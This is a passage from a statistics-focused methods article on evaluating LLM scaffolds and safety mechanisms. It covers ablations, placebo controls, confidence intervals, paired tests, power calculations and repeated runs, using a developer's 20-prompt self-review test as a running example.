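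Choi and colleagues broke the symmetry by freezing the answer of any agent that had answered correctly. With Qwen and five rounds of debate, accuracy on formal logic rose from 50.0% to 68.3%. No real system can do this, because it requires the answer key. Their practical substitutes push agents towards the previous round's majority answer. The best of these averaged 76.3% over the seven benchmarks, against 76.9% for the plain vote. It recovered most of the accuracy lost to debate but did not improve on voting.

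Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) propose a less symmetrical debate in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*. A leader first answers alone, then consults other agents one at a time, and only when the token probabilities in its answer indicate doubt. They contrast the martingale theorem with one by Hu and colleagues, in which debate can beat a vote if at least one agent starts with an answer that fits the truth better than any alternative. Yoa, Sim and colleagues argue that the two theorems describe different situations and that a system should debate only where a correction is likely.

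In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attach a confidence score from 0 to 10 to every answer. They train the model to give scores that match how often it is right, and to consider the other agents' scores when it revises its answer. If confident answers are right more often than doubtful ones and count for more, the expected belief in the right answer rises from round to round, and the martingale result no longer applies.

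The second change, a more diverse set of first answers, improves the starting point without changing the martingale. The code draws ten first answers and keeps five, chosen to include as many different answers as possible. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of questions with at least one correct first answer from 79.2% to 91.0%.

### Parts that overlap or need each other

A system with two new features, like this one, can defeat an ablation that removes one part at a time. Suppose the developer's scaffold added both the self-review step and a paragraph of safety instructions. The bare model gave 8 harmful answers and the full scaffold gave 2. If both parts do the same job, the four possible versions might give these invented counts:

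| Harmful answers out of 20 | No review | Review |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 8 | 2 |
| Instructions | 2 | 2 |

The developer still gets 2 after removing only the review or only the instructions from the full system. Removing both brings the result back to 8, so the single removals don't show that neither part matters.

The parts might instead work only together. Perhaps the review asks whether the draft breaks the rules, and the rules are in the instructions.

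| Harmful answers out of 20 | No review | Review |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 8 | 8 |
| Instructions | 8 | 2 |

Removing either part now raises the number of harmful answers from 2 to 8, so each part seems to prevent 6. Those add up to 12, but the bare model gave only 8 harmful answers. A developer who started from the bare model and added one part at a time would make the opposite mistake and conclude that both are useless.

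A *factorial design* avoids these errors by testing every combination of parts, so two parts need four arms. The developer measures the review's effect both without and with the instructions. In the first table, the review prevents 6 harmful answers without the instructions and none with them. In the second, it prevents none without them and 6 with them. If the two figures agreed, the parts would be working independently, and removing one at a time would have been enough. But the number of arms doubles with each added part, so five parts need 32. Developers can limit the number by crossing only the two or three parts that might overlap.

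The scores that Zhu and colleagues published for their two changes can fill such a table. The scores are simple averages over two models, with eight test scores for each model.

| Accuracy | No confidence scores | Confidence scores |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary first answers | 67.8% | 72.2% |
| Diverse first answers | 71.4% | 72.8% |

Removing both diversity and confidence from the full system lowers the average score by 5.0 points. Removing only diversity lowers it by 0.6 and removing only confidence lowers it by 1.4, so each looks minor when removed alone. These averages suggest that the two features' effects largely overlap, although Zhu and colleagues present them as complementary because one acts before the debate and the other during it. The averages are rough because two of the eight scores cover subjects that a third also includes.

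The confidence arm also received extra training, which might have helped by itself. To check, the team trained another version to choose the best answer without any reward for well-judged confidence. With diverse first answers, it averaged 71.2%, no better than the untrained debaters' 71.4%, so training alone doesn't explain the gain. The full system's lead over a plain vote, which averaged 70.4%, is inconclusive because the full system drew ten first answers and debated for five rounds, which used more compute than the vote.

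### Keeping the form and removing the content

Removing part of a system usually also reduces the computation it uses. Without the self-review step, the model makes fewer calls and never rereads its draft, so an ablation can't show whether the question about harm mattered or whether any rereading would have had the same effect. A *placebo control* keeps a mechanism's form and amount of computation but removes the content that is said to make it work, as a sugar pill does in a drug trial.

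Two studies from 2024, on models that are now long out of date, show how much of a system's performance can remain when parts of it are replaced or removed. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested versions of a system in which GPT-4 solved a puzzle, criticised its own solution and tried again, up to 15 times. They first replaced the model's criticism with a program that reliably checks solutions. Then they reduced the feedback in stages, from naming the first error to saying only that the answer was wrong. The last version gave no feedback and repeated the original prompt until the program accepted an answer.

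| Task (100 problems each) | One answer | Self-critique | Program names first error | Program reports only "wrong" | Program checks, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 (make 24 from four numbers) | 5% | 3% | 38% | 36% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 38% | 40% |
| Blocksworld (plan how to stack blocks) | 40% | 55% | 87% | 60% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld (the same, in disguised words) | 4% | 0% | 8% | 10% | 9% |

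On three of the four tasks, repeating the prompt preserved most or all of the gain from detailed feedback. On Game of 24, the model scored 42% with 25 attempts and no feedback, higher than any version with feedback. The content of the criticism did matter on the fourth task, Blocksworld, where naming the first error raised the score from 68% to 87%.

Self-critique failed on the other tasks largely because GPT-4 was a poor checker. In a separate test, it rejected 113 of 118 correct graph colourings. Extra attempts without a checker didn't help much either, as a vote over 15 answers scored only 6% on Game of 24. A checker can reject a wrong answer but not supply a right one, so it can't raise the score when there is only one answer to check. Repeated attempts and a reliable checker worked only together, as in the second invented table. Researchers still dispute whether newer models can usefully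 criticise their own plans, and *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) credits self-critique with a gain.

The other study concerns ReAct, a way of prompting agents with worked examples in which written thoughts alternate with actions. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) replaced the thoughts in the examples with a stock phrase that contained nothing about the task. On AlfWorld, a text game of household chores, the stock phrase raised the success rate from 27.6% to 30% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 23.3% to 36.6% for GPT-4, but lowered it from 44.7% to 41% for GPT-3.5-Instruct and from 56.6% to 30% for Claude 3 Opus.

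Verma and colleagues conclude that the content of the thoughts hardly matters. That fits the three GPT models but not Opus, which started with the highest score and lost nearly half its successes. GPT-4 and Opus attempted only 60 tasks each, so their figures are rough. The choice of examples had a much clearer effect. When both examples showed a different kind of chore from the one in the test, no model succeeded on more than 6.6% of tasks.

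### Placebo tests from 2026

As a placebo for debate, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi replaced the answers each agent received from the others with answers to unrelated questions, cut or repeated to the same number of characters. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.0% with the irrelevant answers, almost as high as the 56.7% it scored with the real ones.

Hidden Profile is a fairer test of communication because the agents can find the right answer only by pooling what they know. Five agents choose among four candidates. Each agent sees the same four criteria, which favour a decoy, and two of six other criteria, which favour the right candidate.

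Debate scored 18.2% on this task and a vote scored 1.0%. This lead is weak evidence that the agents shared what they knew, because a placebo debate with irrelevant messages scored 24.8%, about what guessing would give. In the logs, the agents passed on all of their private criteria in only 6.0% of the items, and most of their first answers named the decoy. When an agent and its four peers all named the decoy, the agent changed its answer 4.4% of the time in a real debate and 63.0% of the time in the placebo. Real messages probably kept the agents on a shared wrong answer, while irrelevant ones led them to switch more or less at random.

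The result shows that debate's lead over the vote is not evidence that the agents pooled their facts, at least for this small model. It is not enough to conclude that communication did harm, because the placebo debate used 48% more tokens than the real one. The same four candidate names also recur in every item, so a message from another item could mention the right candidate by chance.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) tests an extra training exercise for agents against a series of placebos. The exercise changes the model rather than a scaffold, but the same logic applies. The baseline scored 49.5%, and extra computation without the exercise scored 48.9%. Training on bare, unrelated words gave 61.5%, random words in the proper format 73.4%, the real content in shuffled order 76.0%, and the real content in its proper place 69.3%. A study with only the first and last conditions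 would have reported a gain of about 20 points and credited the content, even though the content added nothing over random words in the proper format.

### A spelling check as the placebo for self-review

In the running example, the developer can replace the harm review with a spelling review. The scaffold still makes a second call, shows the model the same request and draft, and uses the same code to look for a yes or a no. The only difference is that the question, though equally long, asks whether the draft contains spelling mistakes.

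Language models rarely misspell words, so a spelling review would probably flag very few drafts, and the placebo would then involve fewer rewrites than the real step. The developer can correct for this by forcing a spelling rewrite on every request where the harm review led to a rewrite. Both arms then make the same number of calls for each request.

The bare model gave 8 harmful answers and the real self-review gave 2. The placebo arm could come out in several ways.

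| Harmful answers with the spelling review | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| About 8 | A second pass does nothing by itself, and the drop comes from asking about harm. |
| About 5 | A second pass prevents about 3 harmful answers, and asking about harm prevents about 3 more. |
| About 2 | Any second pass would do, and asking about harm adds nothing. |
| Well above 8 | The spelling review does damage, perhaps by turning hesitant, partial answers into complete ones, so comparing self-review with it would exaggerate the benefit. |

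With only 20 requests, chance could easily blur the difference between neighbouring rows.

A result near 2 could also be interpreted in two ways. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may refuse when it reads the request a second time, whatever the scaffold asks about. A sceptic would say that self-review is no better than a spelling check. A defender could reply that rereading the request is part of self-review, and that the placebo accidentally included the part that has the effect. They disagree about what the developer originally claimed, so the developer should write down before the test which part is supposed to produce the effect.

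A placebo can also lower performance by itself. *Form, Not Content?* (2026), a test of whether small coding models use error reports to repair their programs, includes a placebo with the layout of a report but none of its facts. The pilot version of this placebo damaged the task description, so the researchers had to amend the placebo. Any drop in performance with the pilot version could have come from that damage, which would have made real error reports look more useful than they are.

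When the treatment is text, any placebo has to read differently from it, and that difference may have effects of its own. A drug trial can avoid this problem by using a pill that looks exactly like the real one. With text, the best available remedy is to use several placebos with different flaws. *Form, Not Content?* adds a second placebo, which supplies error text from a different task.

The equivalent test for self-review keeps the question about harm but shuffles the verdicts among the 20 requests. Suppose the real review flags 6 drafts, all of them harmful, and the scaffold turns each into a refusal, which leaves 2 of the 8 harmful drafts. If the 6 refusals fall on random requests instead, they block 6 × 8/20 = 2.4 harmful drafts on average and leave 5.6. If the real review leaves 2 harmful drafts and the shuffled one leaves 5 or 6, that would suggest that the review picks out harmful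 drafts. If both leave about the same number, the scaffold is refusing more often without telling harmful drafts from harmless ones.

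## What can twenty test prompts show?

Comparisons with budget-matched baselines and placebos all produce counts, and the developer's counts are out of 20. Another 20 requests of the same kind would probably have given different counts. Before deciding which part of the scaffold caused the drop from 8 harmful answers to 2, the developer has to work out how large a drop chance alone could produce. Samples this small are not unusual, and Kim and colleagues used them for part of their agent study.

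### How uncertain are the two rates?

If the 20 requests are a random draw from a large pool of similar requests, the base model's 40% rate of harmful answers (8 out of 20) is an estimate of its true rate over the whole pool. A 95% *confidence interval* is a range around such an estimate, calculated by a method that would produce a range containing the true rate in 95% of repeated tests.

The *exact* interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, is calculated directly from the probabilities of coin tossing. For 8 harmful answers out of 20, it runs from 19% to 64%. If the true rate were 19%, a draw of 20 requests would produce 8 or more harmful answers only 2.5% of the time. If it were 64%, a draw would produce 8 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. For the wrapped system's 2 out of 20, the same method gives 1% to 32%.

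The difference between the two rates needs its own calculation, because the overlap between their intervals, from 19% to 32%, doesn't mean the true rates could easily be equal. If they were equal, the base model must have been unlucky and the wrapped system lucky in the same test, which is less likely than either alone.

### The usual error bars

Error bars on language-model scores usually come from a simpler method, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out for the field. It relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results varies roughly along a bell curve. If a share p of n answers is harmful, then

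standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

95% interval = p ± 1.96 × standard error

The normal approximation gives a 95% interval of 19% to 61% for 8 out of 20, close to the exact interval. For 2 out of 20 it gives −3% to 23%, but a rate can't be negative. For 0 out of 20 the standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point at 0%, which wrongly implies that 20 clean answers prove the system perfectly safe.

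Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found the same faults in real results from a 20-question test of tool use. They also ran simulations to measure how often the intervals miss the true success rate. In each experiment, they drew 100 true rates at random and, for every rate, simulated 200 tests of each length (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and it did so less often in smaller tests.

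The shortfall can be larger when the true rate is low, as it often is in safety tests. If a system's true rate of harmful answers is 10%, the usual interval from 20 requests contains that rate only 88% of the time. Most of the misses occur when the system gives no harmful answers, because the interval then runs from 0% to 0%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. The Wilson interval keeps the bell curve but calculates the standard error from each candidate true rate instead of the observed rate. The Bayesian interval starts by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, updates on the results, and keeps the middle 95% of the probability. Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval safe but usually wider than necessary.

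| Method | 8 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 19% to 61% | −3% to 23% | 0% to 0% |
| Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | 19% to 64% | 1% to 32% | 0% to 17% |
| Wilson | 22% to 61% | 3% to 30% | 0% to 16% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally plausible | 22% to 62% | 3% to 30% | 0% to 16% |

The bottom three rows barely differ, so avoiding the first row matters much more than choosing among the others. Another popular method, the *bootstrap*, repeatedly resamples the observed results to see how much the average moves, but it doesn't solve the problem either. In separate simulations, Arawjo (2026), *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that nearly all bootstrap intervals were too narrow below 100 prompts, and strongly advises against using them for samples that small.

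Miller and his critics, Bowyer and colleagues, disagree less than the title of the later paper suggests. Miller's justification for the usual formula assumes many questions, and he advises that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000. Bowyer and colleagues accept the formula for tests with thousands of questions. They deliberately give no exact cut-off because the number of questions needed for the formula to be reliable depends on the test.

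### Is the drop larger than chance would produce?

*Fisher's exact test* compares two counts without assuming a bell curve. The two arms produced 40 answers, 10 of them harmful. If self-review made no difference, the harmful answers would be split between the arms at random, as if someone had shuffled all 40 answers and dealt them into two piles of 20. In 3.2% of shuffles, the wrapped system's pile would contain 2 or fewer harmful answers. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles this to 6.5%.

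That is the *p-value*, the probability of a difference at least this large if the mechanism does nothing. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below 0.05, so the drop from 8 to 2, with p = 0.065, narrowly misses. With so few prompts, whether a result is significant can depend on the method. Miller's formula for two separate samples would have given an interval of 5 to 55 points for the drop, which excludes zero and so counts as significant.

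Bowyer and colleagues prefer Bayesian analysis partly because it gives a probability that one system is better than another. A p-value doesn't give this, so 0.065 doesn't mean there is a 6.5% chance that self-review is useless. If every rate is considered equally plausible for each system before the test, the probability that the wrapped system has the lower true rate is about 98%. This is compatible with the p-value, since Fisher's test is conservative with small samples and the Bayesian figure concerns only the direction of the difference, not its size. A reader who already doubted self-review would arrive at a probability below 98%.

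When Verma and colleagues replaced the thoughts in ReAct prompts with a stock phrase, Claude 3 Opus fell from about 34 successes in 60 tasks to 18, while GPT-4 rose from about 14 to 22. If we treat each model's results with the two prompts as separate samples, Fisher's test gives a p-value below 0.01 for Opus's fall and about 0.16 for GPT-4's rise. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the fall but a reasonable one for the rise.

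### The same totals, prompt by prompt

Fisher's test does not account for both systems having received the same 20 requests. Some requests are much more likely than others to lead to a harmful answer from any system. A *paired comparison* removes that variation by comparing the two systems on each request.

*McNemar's test* is the standard paired method for results with only two outcomes. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, uses the test and explains that prompts on which both systems succeed or both fail carry no information about which is better. Only the prompts on which they differ count, and if the systems are equally good, each of those prompts is equally likely to favor either one.

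The developer's totals fit exactly three patterns: self-review repaired 6 harmful answers and caused no new ones, repaired 7 and caused 1, or repaired 8 and caused 2. The first pattern is like six coin tosses that all land the same way. The probability of that is 1/64 in each direction, so the p-value is 2/64, or 0.031.

| Repaired | New failures | Harmful both times | Exact p-value | Mid-p value | 95% interval for the drop |
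|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 5 to 50 points |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.070 | 0.039 | 2 to 53 points |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.109 | 0.065 | −1 to 56 points |

The totals are 8 and 2 in every row, but the exact test is significant only in the first. A reader who sees only the totals can't tell which row applies, so the developer should publish the prompt-by-prompt table, which takes only 20 lines. That table would also show which requests the review made worse, if any. With one run per prompt, though, a new failure may be due only to variation in the model's answers.

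Arawjo recommends the *mid-p* version of McNemar's test for small samples. It counts only half the probability of the exact result observed, which makes it less cautious than the exact test. The intervals in the table use Bonett and Price's method, which performed well in his simulations. In the middle row, the result is significant under the mid-p test but not under the exact test. A developer has to choose between the tests before seeing the results, because choosing afterwards would make it possible to pick the one that gives the preferred result.

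Even in the best row, the drop could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 50 percentage points, so self-review might prevent as few as one harmful answer in every 20 requests or as many as ten.

Pairing matters in large tests too. Miller compares two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, on three benchmarks. Dreadnought leads on two, so a simple tally would favour it. In a paired analysis, only Galleon's lead of 2.5 points on 5,000 maths problems is significant. Dreadnought's lead of 3.1 points on the 164 programming problems of HumanEval has a confidence interval from −1.0 to 7.2.

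Prompts with the same name can differ between two systems. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) describes an experiment she planned in which one arm altered the code repository before the agent saw it and the other did not. She abandoned the pairing because the tasks were no longer the same, even though their labels matched.

Software can do this analysis, but it needs the result for each prompt. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a program that calculates intervals and paired tests from a table with one row per test item. Its analysis of a public ranking of nine models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, found that 3 of the 8 gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Many safety reports omit even the totals. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures by AI developers, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations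 Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both harmful results and trials.

### How many prompts would be enough?

The developer could have predicted most of these difficulties before running anything. *Power* is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80% and calculate the sample they need from the smallest effect worth detecting. For two separate samples with true rates p₁ and p₂, whose average is p̄, the number of prompts per arm is roughly

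n = [ 1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

To tell a rate of 40% from a rate of 20%, the developer needs (1.96√(2 × 0.3 × 0.7) + 0.84√(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8))² / 0.2², or about 82 prompts per arm. The 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms at 5%, the 0.84 sets the power at 80%, and the 0.3 is the average of the two rates.

| True rate falls from 40% to | Prompts needed per arm |
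|---|---|
| 10% | 32 |
| 20% | 82 |
| 30% | 356 |
| 35% | 1,471 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many prompts, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Fisher's test needs somewhat more prompts than these figures indicate.

With 20 prompts per arm, Fisher's test reaches 80% power only if self-review lowers the true rate from 40% to about 3% or less, a drop of about 37 points. If self-review halves the rate to 20%, which would be an excellent result for such a simple addition, the test detects the difference only 19% of the time.

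Pairing, where each prompt is given to both systems, reduces the number of prompts needed. The size of the reduction depends on how often the mechanism causes new failures. If self-review fixes failures on 20% of all requests and never causes a new one, about 39 prompts are enough. If it fixes failures on 25% and causes new ones on 5%, the net effect is the same, but the developer needs about 57 prompts.

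Miller gives a general formula for paired tests, which for one answer per question amounts to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the paired difference / (smallest difference worth detecting)²

In his example, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, don't vary between runs, and have a correlation of 0.5 between the two models. The variance of the difference is then 1/9, and detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 questions. Without pairing, the variance would be 1/6, and the same test would need about 1,450 questions.

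Safety tests need even more prompts when harmful answers are rare. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall in the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,670 prompts per arm. AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used collections of harmful requests, have 520 and 400 prompts, which gives them 22.6% and 18.7% power to detect that fall. Some studies test at a suitable scale. *Safety Game* (2025), for example, tests a method that, like self-review, tries to make a model's output safer without changing the model. It compares variants of the method on the 11,435 items of SafetyBench and reports a power analysis and McNemar's tests.

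Power calculations are useful only if the assumed effect size doesn't come from the test result itself. Jarmak points out that it is circular to calculate, after a disappointing test, the power to detect the difference observed, since a small observed difference always gives low power and a large one high power. The calculation adds almost no information beyond the p-value. She recommends basing it on the smallest improvement that would change a decision, and writing that figure down before the test.

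### Why significant results from small studies exaggerate

A study with low power is likely to miss a real effect and to exaggerate any effect it does find. Suppose self-review lowers the true rate of harmful answers from 40% to 20%, and many developers each test it with 20 fresh requests per arm. About 19% of them get a significant result from Fisher's test. The smallest drop that can reach significance is 25 points, from 5 harmful answers to 0, so every developer who gets a significant result overstates the true 20-point drop. The average drop in these significant results is about 40 points, twice the true one.

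The exaggeration comes from paying attention only to significant results, even though no one in this example has cheated or made a mistake. If the other 81% of developers leave their studies unpublished, a reader who averages the published figures will believe that self-review eliminates nearly all harmful answers, when it eliminates half.

Pairing the prompts doesn't remove the problem. With 20 prompts and no new failures, 5 repairs give a p-value of 0.0625, which is not significant, while 6 repairs give 0.031. A significant paired result therefore always shows a drop of at least 30 points. The developer in the running example has a drop of exactly 30 points, which is significant only in the most favourable case, 6 repairs and no new failures. The true drop may well be 30 points, but if it were 15, a significant result from this test would still show at least 30.

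Larger benchmarks have the same weakness when the differences under study are small. Jarmak cites a 2020 analysis by Card and colleagues, which found that many of the test sets in GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, were too small to confirm the slight improvements that researchers were reporting as records. Choosing the best-scoring of several versions of a system further exaggerates the apparent improvement.

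A developer with a promising result from 20 prompts should therefore expect a smaller effect in the next test and plan for it. If the developer uses the formula to plan for a 30-point drop, the result is only 32 prompts per arm, which is far too few if the true drop is 10 points.

### What zero failures means

Suppose the developer improves the review question and the wrapped system now answers none of the 20 requests harmfully. The true rate of harmful answers may still be well above 0%. A system with a true rate p gives 20 harmless answers with probability (1 − p)²⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives p = 13.9%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 14%. This one-sided bound is lower than the 17% in the earlier table because the exact interval there allowed 2.5% at each end.

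The *rule of three* approximates the upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure as 3/n, which is 15% for 20 prompts. To show that the rate is below 1%, the developer needs 299 prompts without a failure.

| Prompts, none answered harmfully | 95% upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

At a true failure rate of 1%, a service that received 10,000 such requests a day would give 100 harmful answers a day. A 20-prompt test of that service would find no failures 82% of the time.

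Kaur, who works at the research arm of a security company, argues against dismissing clean results. Their value depends on which failure rates are being compared. Twenty clean answers are about 315 times as likely from a system with a 20% failure rate as from one with a 40% rate, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. They are only 1.1 times as likely at 0.5% as at 1%, so they barely help to distinguish those rates. A small test can therefore rule out frequent failures but provides very little evidence about rare ones, and even a low rate may be unacceptable for some catastrophic kinds of misuse.

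The bounds also assume that the prompts are independent and resemble the requests the system will receive in use. Twenty rewordings of one request provide much less evidence than 20 separate requests. Even 299 clean answers to English questions about explosives don't bound the failure rate for other languages or subjects.

### "No significant loss of ability"

Developers of safety mechanisms often also claim that the mechanism causes no significant loss of ability. Suppose the developer gives the base model and the wrapped system 20 difficult exam questions, and each answers 8 correctly. The difference is zero and the p-value is 1. But an approximate 90% interval for the difference runs from −25 to +25 points, so self-review might have reduced the model's ability on these questions by more than half.

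The worst test also makes it easiest to claim that there was no significant loss. Jarmak writes that "insufficient resolution is not evidence that the systems are equal." A developer who uses five questions will almost never find a significant loss, whatever effect the mechanism has.

An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof. It treats a meaningful difference as the starting assumption, which the data have to rule out:

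1. Before the test, the developer chooses a margin, the largest difference small enough to ignore, such as 2 points.
2. Both systems answer the questions, and the developer calculates a 90% interval for the difference between their scores.
3. If the whole interval lies between −2 and +2, the developer can call the systems equivalent within that margin. Otherwise the question stays open, or the interval shows a difference too large to ignore.

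The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate. It has to be very narrow to fit inside a 2-point margin. At a success rate of 40%, and with no real difference between the systems, an 80% chance of passing requires

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.02² ≈ 10,300

unpaired questions per arm. A margin of 5 points would take about 1,640, and one of 10 points about 410. A developer who only wants to rule out a loss, and doesn't mind if the mechanism happens to improve ability, can use one of the two tests and needs about 7,400 for the 2-point margin.

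Few comparisons in this field come close to the precision needed to show that two methods are equivalent. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's comparison of debate with a vote, the interval for the difference was 10 points wide, too wide to show that the methods perform within 2 points of each other.

Choosing the margin requires a judgement about consequences, not just statistics. A two-point loss may be trivial for a shopping assistant and serious for a system that checks drug doses. Pairing reduces the number of questions needed for a strict margin, since a review step should leave most harmless answers unchanged. If the two systems differ in correctness on only 10% of the questions, with equal gains and losses, the 2-point margin requires about 2,100 questions, compared with 10,300 per arm without pairing.

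## Do repeated runs make up for few prompts?

A developer with 20 harmful requests can collect 1,000 answers by giving each request to the system 50 times. This is far easier than writing 980 new requests. But repetition averages out only the variation in scores between answers to the same request, which is often smaller than the variation between requests.

One kind comes from differences between requests, the other from differences between runs of the same request. Suppose that, across the large pool from which the requests come, the base model never answers 42% of requests harmfully, always answers 22% harmfully, and answers the other 36% harmfully half the time. Its true rate is then 40%. The *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean, measures each kind of variation:

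between-prompt variance = 0.42 × (0 − 0.4)² + 0.22 × (1 − 0.4)² + 0.36 × (0.5 − 0.4)² = 0.15

within-prompt variance = 0.36 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.09

Only the 36% of requests with changeable answers contribute to the within-prompt variance. If the developer tests n prompts with K runs each, then

variance of the average = between-prompt variance / n + within-prompt variance / (nK)

and the standard error is the square root of the result.

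| Prompts | Runs per prompt | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 11.0 points |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 9.2 points |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.9 points |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 8.7 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 4.0 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.5 points |

K appears only in the second term, so even unlimited runs of the 20 requests would leave a standard error of √(0.15/20), or 8.7 points. The 95% interval would still extend about 17 points either way. Adding new prompts reduces both terms, so running 1,000 different requests once each gives a much smaller standard error than running 20 requests 50 times each.

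### How much repetition helps in practice

Repetition can divide the variance by at most 1 + within/between. In the example this factor is 1.6, which makes the interval 21% narrower. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the factor for 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, with five runs per problem. After they excluded two models with inconsistent settings, the median was 1.34, so unlimited repetition would narrow the typical model's interval by 14%, and no remaining model's by more than 23%. Repetition helped so little because, on average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems.

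These figures come from one benchmark and a low temperature of 0.3. Answers usually vary more at higher temperatures and on benchmarks with more problems of medium difficulty. But the imbalance also appears outside programming. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analyses an evaluation in which differences between test items accounted for about 80% of the variance. The paper's planning method therefore uses a fixed budget to add new items until all 200 are in use, and only then to vary the wording of the instructions.

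Repetition makes more sense when new prompts are expensive. Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of runs per prompt for a fixed budget:

K = √( within/between × cost of a new prompt / cost of one answer )

If writing and checking a harmful request costs as much as 15 answers, the best number of runs per request in the example is √(0.6 × 15), or 3. With a budget worth 1,000 answers, the developer could test 55 requests three times each, for a standard error of 5.7 points, or 62 requests once each, for 6.2 points. The difference is only half a point, so the exact number of runs matters little.

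A better reason to run each prompt two or three times is that with only one run, the developer can't separate the two variances and so can't tell whether more repetition would be worthwhile. Zhou and colleagues recommend doing a pilot of two or three runs, then spending the remaining budget on new problems.

### Accuracy on these questions or on questions like them

So far the goal has been to estimate a rate for the whole pool of requests, but some testers care only about the questions in their test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST report AI 800-3) uses *benchmark accuracy* for performance on a fixed set of questions and *generalized accuracy* for performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set.

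Benchmark accuracy covers only the 20 requests tested, so its standard error has no between-prompt term. With fifty runs of each request, the standard error is √(0.09/1,000), or 0.9 percentage points, compared with 8.7 for generalized accuracy. The developer could therefore report a precise success rate for these 20 requests and still know little about how the system would handle new ones.

A common mistake is to treat the 1,000 answers as 1,000 independent results. That gives a standard error of 1.5 points, which is too large for benchmark accuracy and far too small for generalized accuracy. Zhou and colleagues found both errors in their data. For GPT-4.1, pooling all 495 runs gave an interval 8.6 points wide. The correct widths were about 4 points for the same 99 problems and 18 points for new problems of the same kind. Using the correct intervals for new problems, they could not tell apart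 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in their ranking of 16.

The distinction also matters for advice about how often to run an agent. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent has to resolve a reported issue in an open-source Python project. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The scores of each combination's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A developer who ran an old and a new version once each could easily mistake such a difference for progress.

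Setting the temperature to 0, which in theory makes a model's output repeatable, did not remove the variation. In one case, two runs of Qwen3-32B at this setting produced the same first 93 tokens and then differed slightly in wording. One run then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task. Agents can diverge like this at many points, because every command affects what the model reads next.

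The team used the spread between runs to calculate how many runs each agent needs for 80% power:

runs per agent = 2 × [ (1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation between runs / difference to detect ]²

With the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference between agents takes about 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. Every run used the same 500 tasks, so the standard deviation doesn't include variation from the choice of tasks. That many runs are therefore enough to establish which agent is better on these 500 tasks, but not which is better on other tasks of the same kind.

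Repeated runs on the same tasks can leave substantial uncertainty about performance on other tasks. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, solved 34.4% of the 500 tasks in one of the scaffolds, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. If runs on different tasks are independent, the within-task variance is about 0.015² × 500, or 0.11. The total variance is 0.344 × 0.656, or 0.23, which leaves about 0.11 between tasks. Even after unlimited runs, the agent's score would have a standard error of about 1.5 points as an estimate of its performance on such tasks in general.

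Benchmark accuracy is the right target for a developer checking whether a change broke anything on a standard set of tasks. A claim that self-review makes a system safer is about requests that nobody has tested, so the right target is generalized accuracy.

### What pairing removes

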